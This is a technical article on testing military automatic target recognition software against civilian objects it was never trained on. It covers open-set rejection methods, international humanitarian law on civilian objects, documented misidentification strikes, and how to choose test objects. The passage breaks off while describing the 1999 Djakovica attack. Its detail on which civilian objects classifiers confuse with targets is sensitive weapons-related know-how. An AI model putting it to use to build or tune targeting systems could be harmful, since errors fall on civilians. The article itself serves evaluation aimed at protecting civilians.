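# Testing target recognition on civilian objects it was never trained on

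## Why accuracy on known targets does not show how civilian objects will be labelled

Automatic target recognition software finds objects of military interest in data from radar, infrared cameras or visible-light cameras and assigns each one to a class, such as tank or rocket launcher. It learns a short, fixed list of classes from labelled example images. The places where armed forces use it also contain objects that are not on the list, such as tractors, crane trucks, water tanks and sheds. Developers usually publish how often the software names the listed vehicles correctly, but even a high figure does not show how it will label a tractor.

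### What goes in and what comes out

The preface to the textbook *Automatic target recognition* (Schachter, 2020) describes a target recogniser as taking in a stream of data and outputting a list of the targets it has detected and recognised. The opening chapter divides this work into two stages. A detector first scans the whole image for anything that stands out from the background. A classifier then examines each of those regions, discards those it classifies as background clutter, and can assign a category to the rest.

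The input is typically an image plus information about how the sensor took it. For an infrared camera on a helicopter, that might include position, altitude, speed, time of day, a terrain map and the laser-measured range. The output is a report that gives, at a minimum, each detection's location in the image and on the map, and the class or classes assigned to it with a probability estimate.

The chapter defines a target as any object of military interest, so the authorities who draw up a target list can include tunnels, fixed sites or commercial vehicles as well as tanks and missile launchers. Any label on the system's list of military targets marks an object as hostile, whatever the object actually is.

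The harm from a wrong hostile label depends on who acts on it. Schachter wrote in 2020 that most recognisers still worked with a person who made the final decision, so an operator could overrule a wrong label. If no operator reviews the label, it alone determines whether the weapon attacks.

### Closed-set and open-set tests

A known class is one that the classifier learned to name in training. In a closed-set test, every object belongs to a known class, so the right answer is always one the classifier can give. Such a test can still be hard. Evaluators use the term operating conditions for everything that might affect performance, including vehicle damage, turret position, background, weather and sensor angle, and they can sort test images into bins by condition. A burnt-out tank seen at dusk from an unusual angle is difficult to recognise, but it still belongs in a closed-set test because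 "tank" is a known class.

An open-set test also contains unfamiliar objects, meaning objects whose type was not in any training class or among the developers' training counterexamples. Every class name on the system's list is wrong for these objects.

A classifier can be accurate on the targets it was trained on and still label civilian objects as targets. Suppose one knows five classes: a tank, a wheeled troop carrier, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, a wheeled howitzer and a wheeled scout car. Evaluators show it 200 new images of each, and it names 990 of the 1,000 correctly, or 99%. They then show it 100 images of tracked farm tractors, and it names all 100 of them tanks.

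The classifier is working as trained. Training adjusts it until its labels match the examples, and it can use any feature that separates the five classes. Here the tank is the only vehicle that runs on tracks, so tracks alone are enough to identify it, and the classifier never had to learn anything about guns or turrets. The features a real neural network learns are much harder to identify, but it too can use any that separate its classes, because training penalises it only for confusing those classes with one another, not for how it labels other objects.

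The classifier also has only five possible outputs, all of them military. It has no "none of these" option, so it will give every tractor, shed and combine harvester a hostile label. This is predictable before any test. Which of the five labels an object gets depends on what it happens to resemble.

In symbols, closed-set accuracy is

A = P(label is correct | object belongs to a known class),

while the quantity of interest for civilian objects is

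H = P(label is hostile | object is an unfamiliar civilian object).

The probabilities A and H are conditional on sets of objects that don't overlap, so the value of A places no limit on H. For the classifier in the example, A is 0.99 and H is 1. A second classifier could give the same answers on the 1,000 military images but decline to label any tractor, and both would get the same score on a closed-set test.

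Pooling known targets and tractors into one accuracy figure doesn't fix this. With 100 tractors in the test, the first classifier gets 990 of 1,100 images right, or 90%. With only ten, it gets 990 of 1,010 right, or 98%, even though it makes the same mistake on every tractor. The pooled figure mostly reflects how many tractors the evaluators included.

Counting false alarms is also a poor substitute for testing on civilian objects. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a false alarm as a detection that matches no target in the truth database, the record of what was in the scene. This covers both man-made objects and natural clutter, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees. A recogniser could have a low false-alarm count over empty scrubland and still label every tractor a tank, because the scrubland had no tractors in it.

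### Rejection, thresholds and confusers

The first classifier had no output for objects that belong to none of the known classes. The usual way to provide this output, called rejection, is to set a score threshold below which the system does not assign the object to any known class.

Suppose the classifier spreads a total score of 1 over its five classes, as many do, and gives one tracked tractor 0.96 for tank and 0.01 for each of the others. With the threshold at 0.90, the tractor keeps its hostile label. The 0.96 measures how strongly the classifier favours tank over the other four classes, assuming the object belongs to one of the five. The tractor belongs to none of them, so the score does not mean that it is almost certainly a tank. A wheeled tractor that slightly resembles several of the classes might score only 0.55 for its best label, and the system would reject it.

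The threshold also applies to real targets, so if 50 of the 1,000 military images have a best score under 0.90, the system now rejects those 50 as well. Raising the threshold usually reduces the number of tractors labelled hostile but increases the number of missed tanks, and a developer can reach almost any figure for one by accepting a worse figure for the other. A rate of hostile labels therefore means little without the threshold. Rejection methods differ mainly in which score they compare with the threshold, and some scores separate tractors from tanks far better than others.

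A confuser is a non-target object that evaluators include in a test because the system may mistake it for a target. Schachter attributes the pairing of "assigned targets" and "confusers" to a test centre of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Readers of test results need to know which of two kinds of confuser the evaluators used. Developers also train the system on in-library confusers, as counterexamples, to teach it to reject those particular objects. They keep out-of-library confusers out of training. If a developer trains a system on images of fuel trucks marked "not a target" and then tests it on other images of fuel trucks, a good result shows that the system learned to reject fuel trucks, but it is weak evidence about how the system will label crane trucks, which were not in its training data.

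| Object in the test | Part in training | Term | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Class to name | Known class | "Tank" |
| Tank, from an angle absent from training | Class to name, in other views | Known class, new operating condition | "Tank" |
| Fuel truck | Counterexample | In-library confuser | Rejection |
| Crane truck | None | Unfamiliar object; out-of-library confuser | Rejection |

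An unfamiliar object may be an enemy vehicle whose model is missing from the list of known targets. Labelling that vehicle hostile is a much less serious mistake than labelling a crane truck hostile. A test that includes both kinds of object gives a figure for civilian objects only if it reports their results separately.

### A class that the law defines by exclusion

If a classifier labels tractors as tanks, training it on tractors helps, and the same is true of cranes and sheds. But developers can't add every missing class, for reasons that lie partly in the law of war.

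Article 52 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (quoted from the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*) forbids attacks on civilian objects. Its first paragraph defines these as "all objects which are not military objectives as defined in paragraph 2". Among objects, paragraph 2 limits military objectives to those that "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

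Sassòli and Cameron (2006), in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*, state that civilian objects "cannot be positively defined". They see a benefit in this, since it underlines that the overwhelming majority of things are off limits. They also show that lawmakers first tried listing military objectives. In 1923 a commission of jurists drew up rules for air warfare that named the permitted targets, among them military works, depots and well-known centres of arms production. In 1956 the Red Cross committee attached a list of military objectives to a set of draft rules. The 1923 rules never became a convention, and the treaty adopted in 1977 relies on a general definition instead.

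A target recogniser works from a list of targets, which can include objects that are not military objectives under Article 52 and omit objects that are. Paragraph 2 gives four grounds for treating an object as a military objective: nature, location, purpose and use. An image of a single object is mostly evidence of its nature, because the other three depend on facts outside the picture. A tractor that tows a howitzer to its firing position may become a military objective through its use, but it still looks like a tractor. Evaluators who count a tractor as civilian are therefore assuming that it is doing ordinary work, which is reasonable, but they ought to state that assumption.

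Civilian objects are all objects that are not military objectives, so an evaluator cannot list every kind, as they could list the tank models in an enemy's army. Any set of test objects is therefore a finite sample from an unlimited class.

Article 52 also has a rule on doubt, in paragraph 3. It applies to "an object which is normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a house or other dwelling, or a school. If there is doubt whether such an object "is being used to make an effective contribution to military action", then "it shall be presumed not to be so used". This is narrower than a general instruction to hold fire when unsure, which people sometimes take it to be.

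The presumption thus applies to objects already known to be ordinarily civilian, and it resolves doubt about their present use. When a classifier's output is split between "tank" and "combine harvester", the doubt is about what the object is. Trucks raise another difficulty because both armies and haulage firms use them, and it is arguable whether an unidentified truck counts as normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The Protocol's rule for people, in Article 50, has no such qualification, so a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

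Doubt about identity fits better under Article 57. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is not a civilian object, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Article 36 applies earlier, requiring a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Results from open-set tests seem clearly useful for such a review, though none of these articles prescribes a test or sets a tolerable error rate.

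Sassòli and Cameron point out that important air powers have not joined the Protocol, but argue that customary law still applies the same rules to air attacks on land targets as to attacks by ground forces. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, France objected to the ban on attacking civilian objects, arguing that in many situations of self-defence nobody could tell them from military objectives.

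### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a report by *The New York Times* that operators sent the drone towards the gas station and its software was to choose the object to attack, probably propane tanks, from types it was trained to recognise. The report relies on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage and computer code from drones of this kind. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target.

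None of these reports describes an open-set error, in which the software mistakes an unfamiliar object for something on its list. If they are right about the propane tanks, the software picked an object from a known class, and a closed-set test would have scored the choice as correct. The objection is that the developers put propane tanks on the list, although a gas station's tanks are ordinarily civilian objects. An open-set test of the classifier would not have detected that problem.

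## How a classifier names or rejects an unfamiliar object

The five-class classifier described above gives every tractor a hostile label because its last calculation compares the known classes only with one another. Engineers can add rejection by changing that calculation, checking the numbers that feed it, or training the network differently. Each method fails to reject some kinds of unfamiliar object.

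### From image to label

A neural network passes the pixels of an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers in the last layer before the class scores, often several hundred of them, are called features. Training adjusts the network until the features differ between the known classes. Few features correspond to anything with a name, but suppose a network has only three, which respond to a long slanted load behind a cab, to wheels and to a turret.

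The network then computes one score per class, called a logit. It multiplies each feature by that class's weight for the feature, adds up the products and adds a fixed offset:

z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c

The logit for class c is w_c · f(x) + b_c, where f(x) is the list of features for image x, and w_c and b_c are the class's weights and offset. For example, a crane truck driving with its boom folded down might have the features 1.5, 1.0 and 0. If the weights for "rocket launcher" are 2, 1 and −1 and the offset is 0, the truck's logit for that class is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.0 − 1 × 0 = 4.0. The other classes have their own weights, which give lower logits for this truck.

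A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The sum runs over the known classes. For "rocket launcher", e^4.0 is 54.6 and the five exponentials add up to 60.3, so the probability is 0.905. The classifier labels the crane truck a rocket launcher. The table compares the truck with a real launcher half hidden behind a shed.

| Class | Logit, crane truck | Logit, real launcher | Softmax probability, both |
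|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 4.0 | 9.0 | 0.905 |
| Howitzer | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.045 |
| Troop carrier | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.027 |
| Scout car | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.017 |
| Tank | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.006 |

The launcher's logits are all 5 higher than the crane truck's, yet the probabilities are identical. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so softmax discards the logits' overall level. The crane truck shows only weak signs of being a launcher, but even weaker signs of being anything else on the list. In work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes, Xiao, Li and colleagues trace the problem to softmax dividing all the probability among known classes and leaving none for an unknown one (*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, 2024).

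Calibration does not solve the problem of unfamiliar objects. Developers calibrate a classifier by adjusting its probabilities until, say, 90% of the labels it gives with probability 0.9 are correct. *MetaMax* (2022) points out that the conventional calibration methods assume a closed set, where every object belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, and cites work in which they did poorly on open sets, which include objects from other classes.

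### Thresholds on the highest probability or logit

The simplest rule applies the threshold to the highest softmax probability. It assumes that an unfamiliar object will spread its probability over all the classes, about 0.2 each in a five-class system. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. The crane truck passes a threshold of 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.95 rejects the crane truck but also rejects the half-hidden launcher.

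If the system rejects any image whose highest logit is below 6.0, it rejects the crane truck and keeps the launcher. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) proposed this rule in *Open-Set Recognition* after observing how features change during training. At first, images from known and unknown classes had feature vectors of similar length (the square root of the sum of squares). The length then grew much more for known classes, but softmax cancels much of that information.

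One comparison tested the two rules on six small image benchmarks using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. With the same improved training, the logit rule had the higher AUROC on all six, but only by 0.003 to 0.035.

A related score, the energy, is computed from all the logits as E = −log Σ_k e^(z_k). Lyu and Beksi (2026) treat high energy as a sign of an unknown class in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*. The crane truck's energy is −4.1 and the launcher's is −9.1, so a threshold between the two separates them.

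The logit rule fails when an unfamiliar object has a strong version of a target's pattern. A larger crane truck with 4.0 on the first feature gets a launcher logit of 2 × 4.0 + 1 × 1.0 = 9.0, the same as the real launcher's.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to an already trained network. It first averages the logits of each class's correctly classified training images to get a typical pattern for that class. For a hammerhead shark, the pattern includes fairly high logits for great white sharks and whales and low ones for baseballs.

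It then measures how far each of those training images lies from the average and keeps the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiments. It fits a Weibull distribution to them, a suitable choice according to extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. The fitted curve gives F_c(d), the estimated probability that an image at distance d from the average is an outlier for class c.

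When a new image arrives, OpenMax corrects the logits of its highest-ranked classes (ten in their experiments) and moves the amount it removes to the unknown class:

new z_c = z_c × (1 − r_c F_c(d_c)), and z_unknown = Σ_c z_c r_c F_c(d_c)

The factor r_c makes the correction smaller for lower-ranked classes. The system then applies softmax to the known classes plus the unknown one, and rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability or if no class reaches a threshold probability.

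If the crane truck's pattern of logits is unusual for a launcher and r × F is 0.8, the launcher logit falls from 4.0 to 0.8 and the unknown class gets the other 3.2. This ignores the small corrections to other classes. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.76, so the system rejects the truck.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on 1,000 classes of photograph. They used 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 classes outside its training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial pictures that people cannot recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was very good at rejecting the fooling images, but a target recogniser used over farmland will rarely encounter anything like them.

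Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably not reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, because the two produce nearly the same pattern of logits. They train OpenMax without confusers but suggest choosing its settings with a sample of open-set images.

### Distance to class centres

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance among the features instead of the logits. They compute the average feature list μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The score of a new image is

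M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The confidence score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the object's features to the nearest class centre. The covariance matrix rescales each difference by the feature's typical spread within a class. If one feature typically varies by 2 and another by 0.5, and the two vary independently, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 16 for the second. An object far from every centre gets a low score, even though a plain softmax network can be confident about it. The method needs no retraining.

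Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar objects. With thresholds that kept 95% of known images, they rejected 32% of the house numbers using the highest softmax probability and 55% using the basic distance score. The distance method rejected 96% when they also altered each input slightly to increase its score and combined distances from several layers of the network.

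House numbers look quite unlike animals and vehicles, though. The earlier layers, which often separated unfamiliar images better than the last layer did, respond to simple properties such as edges and texture. A crane truck and a rocket launcher seen in the same field by the same sensor may not differ much in those properties.

### Feature magnitude and the Objectosphere loss

Many object detectors have a background class, an extra output trained on assorted counterexamples. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, argue that this class forces the network to gather all other objects into one region of the feature space, however different they are. They instead train the network to produce features near zero for counterexamples.

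Training minimises a quantity called the loss. Their Objectosphere loss has one form for an image of known class c and another for a counterexample:

known: −log p_c + λ max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)²

counterexample: −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k + λ ‖f‖²

C is the number of known classes, ‖f‖ is the length of the feature list, ξ is the minimum length wanted for known objects, and λ sets the weight on length. The first term for a counterexample is smallest when every class gets the same probability, and the second pushes the features toward zero. If the classifier has no offsets, zero features make every logit zero, so with five classes each gets a probability of exactly 0.2. At test time the developer can threshold p_c × ‖f‖, so that an object needs both a high probability for one class and long features to be named.

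Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, with letters as counterexamples, and tested them on characters of the Devanagari script. In an ordinary network, the average feature length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari. In a network trained with the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 77 and 2. They set each network's threshold to accept 1% of the Devanagari characters as digits. At that threshold, the ordinary network correctly named 8% of the digits, a network with a background class named 75%, and the Objectosphere network named 97%.

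The method helped much less with photographs. The networks were trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the groups of classes in a related set, CIFAR-100, were divided into counterexamples and unfamiliar objects. With thresholds set to accept 1% of the unfamiliar images, the ordinary network correctly named 23% of known images, the background-class network 34%, and the Objectosphere network 43% when its threshold used p_c × ‖f‖. Even at 43%, a real system would miss more than half the targets.

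Training with letters as counterexamples helped the digit network reject photographs, but training with photographs did not help it reject letters. A developer who trains a target recogniser with bushes and boulders as counterexamples should therefore not expect it to reject crane trucks.

### One binary classifier per class

Softmax divides a fixed total among the classes. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, using the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The "rocket launcher" output trains on launchers as positive examples and on the other known classes as negative ones. An object can score low on every output, in which case the system rejects it.

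The natural threshold is 0.5, but Shu and colleagues found it too lenient, because unseen classes can fall between that boundary and the region where the real examples cluster. They set the threshold for class i at

t_i = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_i)

where σ_i measures how far the scores of the class's own training examples typically fall below 1. If σ is 0.05 for launchers, the threshold is 0.85. A crane truck with a logit of 1.5 scores 0.82, so the system rejects it, although it would have passed at 0.5.

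Shu and colleagues tested the method only on text. Trained on five of 20 newsgroup topics and tested on all 20, it scored 82 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the known classes and rejection. OpenMax scored 36. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) reports that the method also works well on images and clearly beats OpenMax there.

The launcher output's negative training examples come only from the other known classes. If none of those classes carries a long slanted load, the output can give a high score to any vehicle that does, including a crane truck.

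Some of these methods need example confusers, which leaves fewer unfamiliar object types for the test.

| Method | Confusers in training | Confusers for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability or logit | No | Only if developers set the threshold with them |
| OpenMax | No | Yes, a sample |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Optional; Lee and colleagues also tuned it on training images alone |
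| Objectosphere loss | Yes | Yes; developers can hold back some counterexample classes for this |
| One binary classifier per class | No | No; the thresholds come from the known classes |

### Objects that share parts with a target

All these scores depend on the network's features. If a crane truck and a rocket launcher produce the same features, they get the same logits, distances and sigmoid outputs, so no threshold can separate them. A haystack is easier to reject because it probably produces weak features that lie far from every class centre.

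Such overlap is likely for the same reason that the five-class classifier labelled tractors as tanks. A network may identify launchers only by their row of tubes, and so give that label to a truck carrying drainage pipes, or it may mistake a crane's boom for a howitzer's barrel. Counterexamples help if they resemble the targets so closely that the network must learn the missing distinction.

Dhamija and colleagues' ordinary digit network had more trouble rejecting unfamiliar images that resembled digits. When set to reject 99% of Devanagari characters, which are also handwritten, it correctly identified only 8% of digits. When set to reject 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs, it correctly identified 93% of digits.

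Vaze and colleagues measured resemblance directly. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 bird species, then sorted the remaining species by how many of 312 labelled visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, they shared with those 100. With the logit rule, AUROC was 0.88 for the least similar species and 0.79 for the more similar ones. For aircraft it was 0.91 and 0.82. In a separate test with 1,000 known classes of photograph, raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006. Choosing unknown classes for their similarity to the known ones lowered it by about ten times as much.

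### Closed-set accuracy and open-set performance

Vaze and colleagues found in 2021 that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at rejecting unknown ones. Across three methods and the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for rejection had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Researchers had long treated naming and rejection as separate problems, and some had expected a very accurate classifier to be worse at rejection because it had fitted its own classes too closely.

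A larger test compared different kinds of network trained on the same 1,000 classes of photograph. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the training classes and 0.63 when they were not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

On one benchmark, longer training, more varied images and other standard techniques also raised accuracy from 64% to 84% and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. Many published rejection methods had looked good partly because researchers compared them with a poorly trained baseline. When Vaze and colleagues trained the baseline as carefully as the specialised methods, it roughly matched the best of them.

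There are two proposed explanations for why more accurate classifiers tend to be better at rejecting unfamiliar objects. The first is that a network with lower error tends to have better-calibrated probabilities, so low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong. The second is that stronger training lengthens the feature vectors of clear examples while keeping those of uncertain ones short, and images from new classes tend to resemble the uncertain ones.

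The correlation helps a developer choose between networks that face the same unknown classes, but the developer can't tell from the chosen network's accuracy how often it will label unfamiliar civilian objects as hostile. One network in the same study classified 79% of known images correctly, and its AUROC was 0.79 on one set of unknown classes and 0.73 on another.

Vaze and colleagues also noticed that the link between accuracy and rejection was less clear at very high accuracies, possibly because it weakens there. A recogniser that names 99% of its listed vehicles correctly would be in that range, so a further gain in accuracy would be weak evidence that it rejects unfamiliar objects better.

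### Overconfidence and fine-grained classes since 2025

Later work has concentrated on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute much overconfidence to overlap in the feature space, where an unknown object that falls among a known class's examples gets a high score because it is close to them. They add that methods based on class centres also fail on such an object, since it is near a centre.

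Their alternative adds random noise to the network's weights several times and measures how much the output changes. The output changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones, so they used the size of the change to tell the two apart. But where classes overlapped, the changes overlapped too, so they trained two more classifiers to separate the known training data from inputs that the noise test had flagged as unknown.

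The whole system beat five other methods on most measures across three datasets that are not standard image benchmarks. The developers chose the settings using validation data that contained the same unknown classes as the test, so the results are weaker evidence of how the system handles types of object they have never seen.

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to improve the features themselves, without using counterexamples. They want each known class to form a compact cluster far from the others, leaving the space between for unknown objects. To do this, they adjust label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened answers, such as 0.92 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of four others. They apply less smoothing to examples near a competing class than to those far from one, so training pulls the nearby examples harder towards their own class.

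On Vaze and colleagues' similarity benchmark, the change generally improved AUROC, closed-set accuracy and a combined measure of naming and rejection for four existing training methods. The largest AUROC gain, 4.7%, is smaller than the drop of about nine points they measured between dissimilar and similar birds.

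## Choosing the unfamiliar objects

In the bird and aircraft tests, classifiers were worse at rejecting unfamiliar images that shared many features with the known classes. Whoever picks the test objects therefore has a good deal of control over the result. Almost any target recogniser will look safe on haystacks and bungalows, and many will look dangerous on crane trucks. Evaluators can limit that control by making their choices in a fixed order and recording them before anyone runs the classifier. They first specify the place and season of use and list the civilian objects found there. They then draw a sample from the list, and only afterwards add objects that look like targets.

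### Place, season and sensor

A hostile-label rate is the share of objects in a set that the system labels hostile, so it has to be clear which objects belong to the set. "Civilian objects" is too open-ended. A clearer definition would be "civilian objects in one farming district between June and September, seen by a drone's infrared camera from 500 to 1,000 metres up".

The season changes the objects as well as the background, so results on images from August are weak evidence of how a system will perform in February. Combine harvesters spend most of the year in sheds and then work in the open for a few weeks. Growers put up plastic tunnels and later remove them. Snow hides wheels, and summer sun can heat a parked trailer until it stands out in an infrared image much as a vehicle with a warm engine does.

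The description should also cover the sensor. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that a measured probability predicts later performance only to the extent that the later data resemble the test data. Its examples of a poor match include dead insects on the window in front of an infrared sensor and aircraft vibration, which a clean camera on a tripod would not reproduce. The chapter also advises testers to define even simple terms such as day and night. This matters for infrared images because a field looks quite different an hour after sunset than it does before dawn.

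### The inventory

Evaluators next list the object types in the area. Each type, such as one model of combine harvester, counts as one unit in the test, however many pictures evaluators take of it. A truck carrying pipes can count as a different type from the same truck empty, because the load changes what the sensor picks up.

No single source covers everything. Vehicle registers usually give the make, model and number of road vehicles, but they may leave out machines that never use a public road, and an entry for a truck may not mention the drill mounted on it. Farm-machinery statistics cover tractors, harvesters and sprayers, often by category instead of by model, and can miss harvesters that contractors bring in from elsewhere. Business records help find firms that drill wells, pump concrete, hire out cranes or deliver gas cylinders. Aerial and satellite images show things that nobody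 registers, such as greenhouses, water tanks, pipes stacked beside a ditch and tarpaulin shelters over hay, but they show only what was outdoors that day and seldom reveal a machine's model.

Evaluators can check the finished list by visiting, say, 20 randomly chosen places in the district and noting every object they see. If 380 of 400 objects belong to types on the list, the list covers about 95% of the objects in the district, and evaluators can add the types of the other 20.

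With an inventory, evaluators can take pictures of objects whose identity they already know. If they instead flew the system over the whole district and counted its wrong labels, someone would have to identify every object on the ground. *Definitions and Performance Measures* calculates that, to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would need this information for an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which it calls infeasible.

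### Drawing the sample

Suppose the district has 2,000 working machines, of which 700 are one model of tractor and two are drilling rigs. If evaluators draw 40 machines at random, they will get about 14 of those tractors, and the chance of getting at least one drilling rig is about 4%. If they instead draw 40 object types, giving each type the same chance, the rig is as likely to appear as the tractor.

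Drawing individual objects at random mostly selects the kinds that the system will meet most often. Drawing types of object covers more variety. Too little variety is usually what limits a test of this kind, since the fifteenth picture of one tractor adds little to the first fourteen. Evaluators who draw types should also record how many of each the district has, so that they can later calculate a rate across either objects or types.

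It is best to sort the inventory into groups, such as harvesters, trucks and buildings, and draw from each group separately, so that no group drops out by chance. A random number generator should set the order within each group. When evaluators can't find or hire a type they have drawn, they take the next one in the random order and record the change. Without that rule, they will tend to take whatever the nearest farm has, because collecting data is often the main cost of developing a recogniser and can involve renting the site, the vehicles and their drivers.

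The sample has to come from the whole inventory, including the types that look most like targets. If evaluators set aside the crane trucks and drilling rigs as hard cases before drawing the sample, its hostile-label rate will be lower than the rate for the district as a whole.

### Hard cases and kinds of resemblance

Hard cases are objects that evaluators add because they resemble a target. Evaluators use them to find mistakes that a modest random sample would probably miss, but they don't represent the district. They should be scored separately from the sample, because a pooled rate would depend on how many hard cases were added, just as pooled accuracy depended on the number of tractors.

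Resemblance can come from several properties, and an object may have more than one of them.

| Resemblance | What looks alike | Civilian examples | Possible wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Overall shape and size | Combine harvester, tracked tractor, tarpaulin shelter | Tank; vehicle under camouflage netting |
| Mounted equipment | A long or boxy structure fixed to a truck | Drilling rig, concrete pump, crane truck | Rocket launcher, howitzer |
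| Load | What a vehicle carries | Drainage pipes, gas cylinders | Rockets, rocket launcher |
| Heat pattern | Position and strength of warm patches in infrared | Harvester that has just stopped work, generator on a trailer, heated greenhouse | Armoured vehicle with a warm engine |
| Radar reflections | Number, brightness and spacing of strong echoes | Metal greenhouse frame, steel trailer, folded crane boom | Any vehicle with a similar pattern of echoes |

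A crop sprayer and a combine harvester seen at night in infrared are obvious candidates for a test, because such machines have already been publicly misidentified as tanks. In June 2023 the Russian military circulated night footage from a helicopter, which it claimed showed the destruction of Leopard tanks. An Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2023) identified a self-propelled crop sprayer and two combine harvesters parked in a field. The vehicle that the missile hit stood high off the ground on four large wheels, whereas a Leopard 2 is low and runs on tracks. Pro-war Russian bloggers reached the same conclusion from the outlines, and Russian Life (2023) lists the John Deere models that one of their channels named. It is unclear whether the helicopter's crew believed they were firing at a tank or whether the mistake arose later, when someone described the video.

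In infrared images, much of a vehicle can be the same temperature as the ground, so that only a few hot areas around the engine and exhaust stand out. Two machines with different bodies may then look alike. Radar images depend on how surfaces reflect the signal. Metal plates that meet at right angles return a strong echo, so the corner between a trailer's floor and its side can be brighter than much larger parts of the vehicle.

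For this reason, evaluators should judge resemblance from images taken by the sensor under test, not from photographs. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) describes an experiment in which ten people searched 1,560 simulated radar images for a mobile missile launcher. The scenes contained up to four M-548 military cargo vehicles as confusers. The number of cargo vehicles did not affect how often people found the launcher or reported one that wasn't there, although they took longer when a scene held two or three. One explanation the paper offers is that the cargo vehicle's radar echo differed too much from the launcher's to confuse anyone. An evaluator who had used that vehicle for the hard cases would have made the test easy without knowing it.

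A "similarity tree" can make judgements of resemblance less subjective. See and colleagues describe an earlier study in which O'Kane, Biederman and others built one from infrared images of 15 Russian and American military vehicles. The first branch separated wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, and later branches separated them by features such as a gun or a cargo bed. The distance between two vehicles was the number of branching points that separated them. Two light vehicles that differed only in whether the cab had doors were 1 apart, while one of them and a T-62 tank were 9 apart. When 18 tank gunners tried to identify the vehicles, 25% of their confusions were between vehicles at distance 1 and fewer than 5% were between vehicles at distance 9. The correlation between distance and confusion rate was −0.88.

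An evaluator can place civilian objects on such a tree beside the listed targets. A crane truck and a truck-mounted rocket launcher both have wheels, a cab at the front and something long on the back, so they would be one or two steps apart. This would give a written reason for choosing the crane truck over a bread van. But the tree predicted gunners' errors, and a neural network can rely on features that no person would think to include. A list of hard cases based on human judgement will miss some of the network's errors, so evaluators also search for failures after running the sample.

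Which objects make good hard cases also depends on the whole target list. In another study that See and colleagues summarise, people identified four tracked and four wheeled military vehicles in noisy images. They usually named the Abrams tank correctly, but when shown an experimental tank called the Concept, they answered "Abrams" as often as "Concept". Features that separate the vehicles in one set may not separate those in another. Evaluators therefore need to choose the hard cases again if a developer adds a class to a recogniser, even though the district and its machines are the same.

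### Mistakes that people have made

Records of past attacks are another source of hard cases. They can suggest objects and situations that an evaluator working from a register would not think of, as two well-documented strikes show.

On 14 April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed vehicles on roads near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing about 70 to 75 people and injuring around 100. The Yugoslav government said the vehicles were a convoy of Albanian refugees, mostly women, children and old people, in cars, on tractors and on carts. A committee later reviewed the attack for the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

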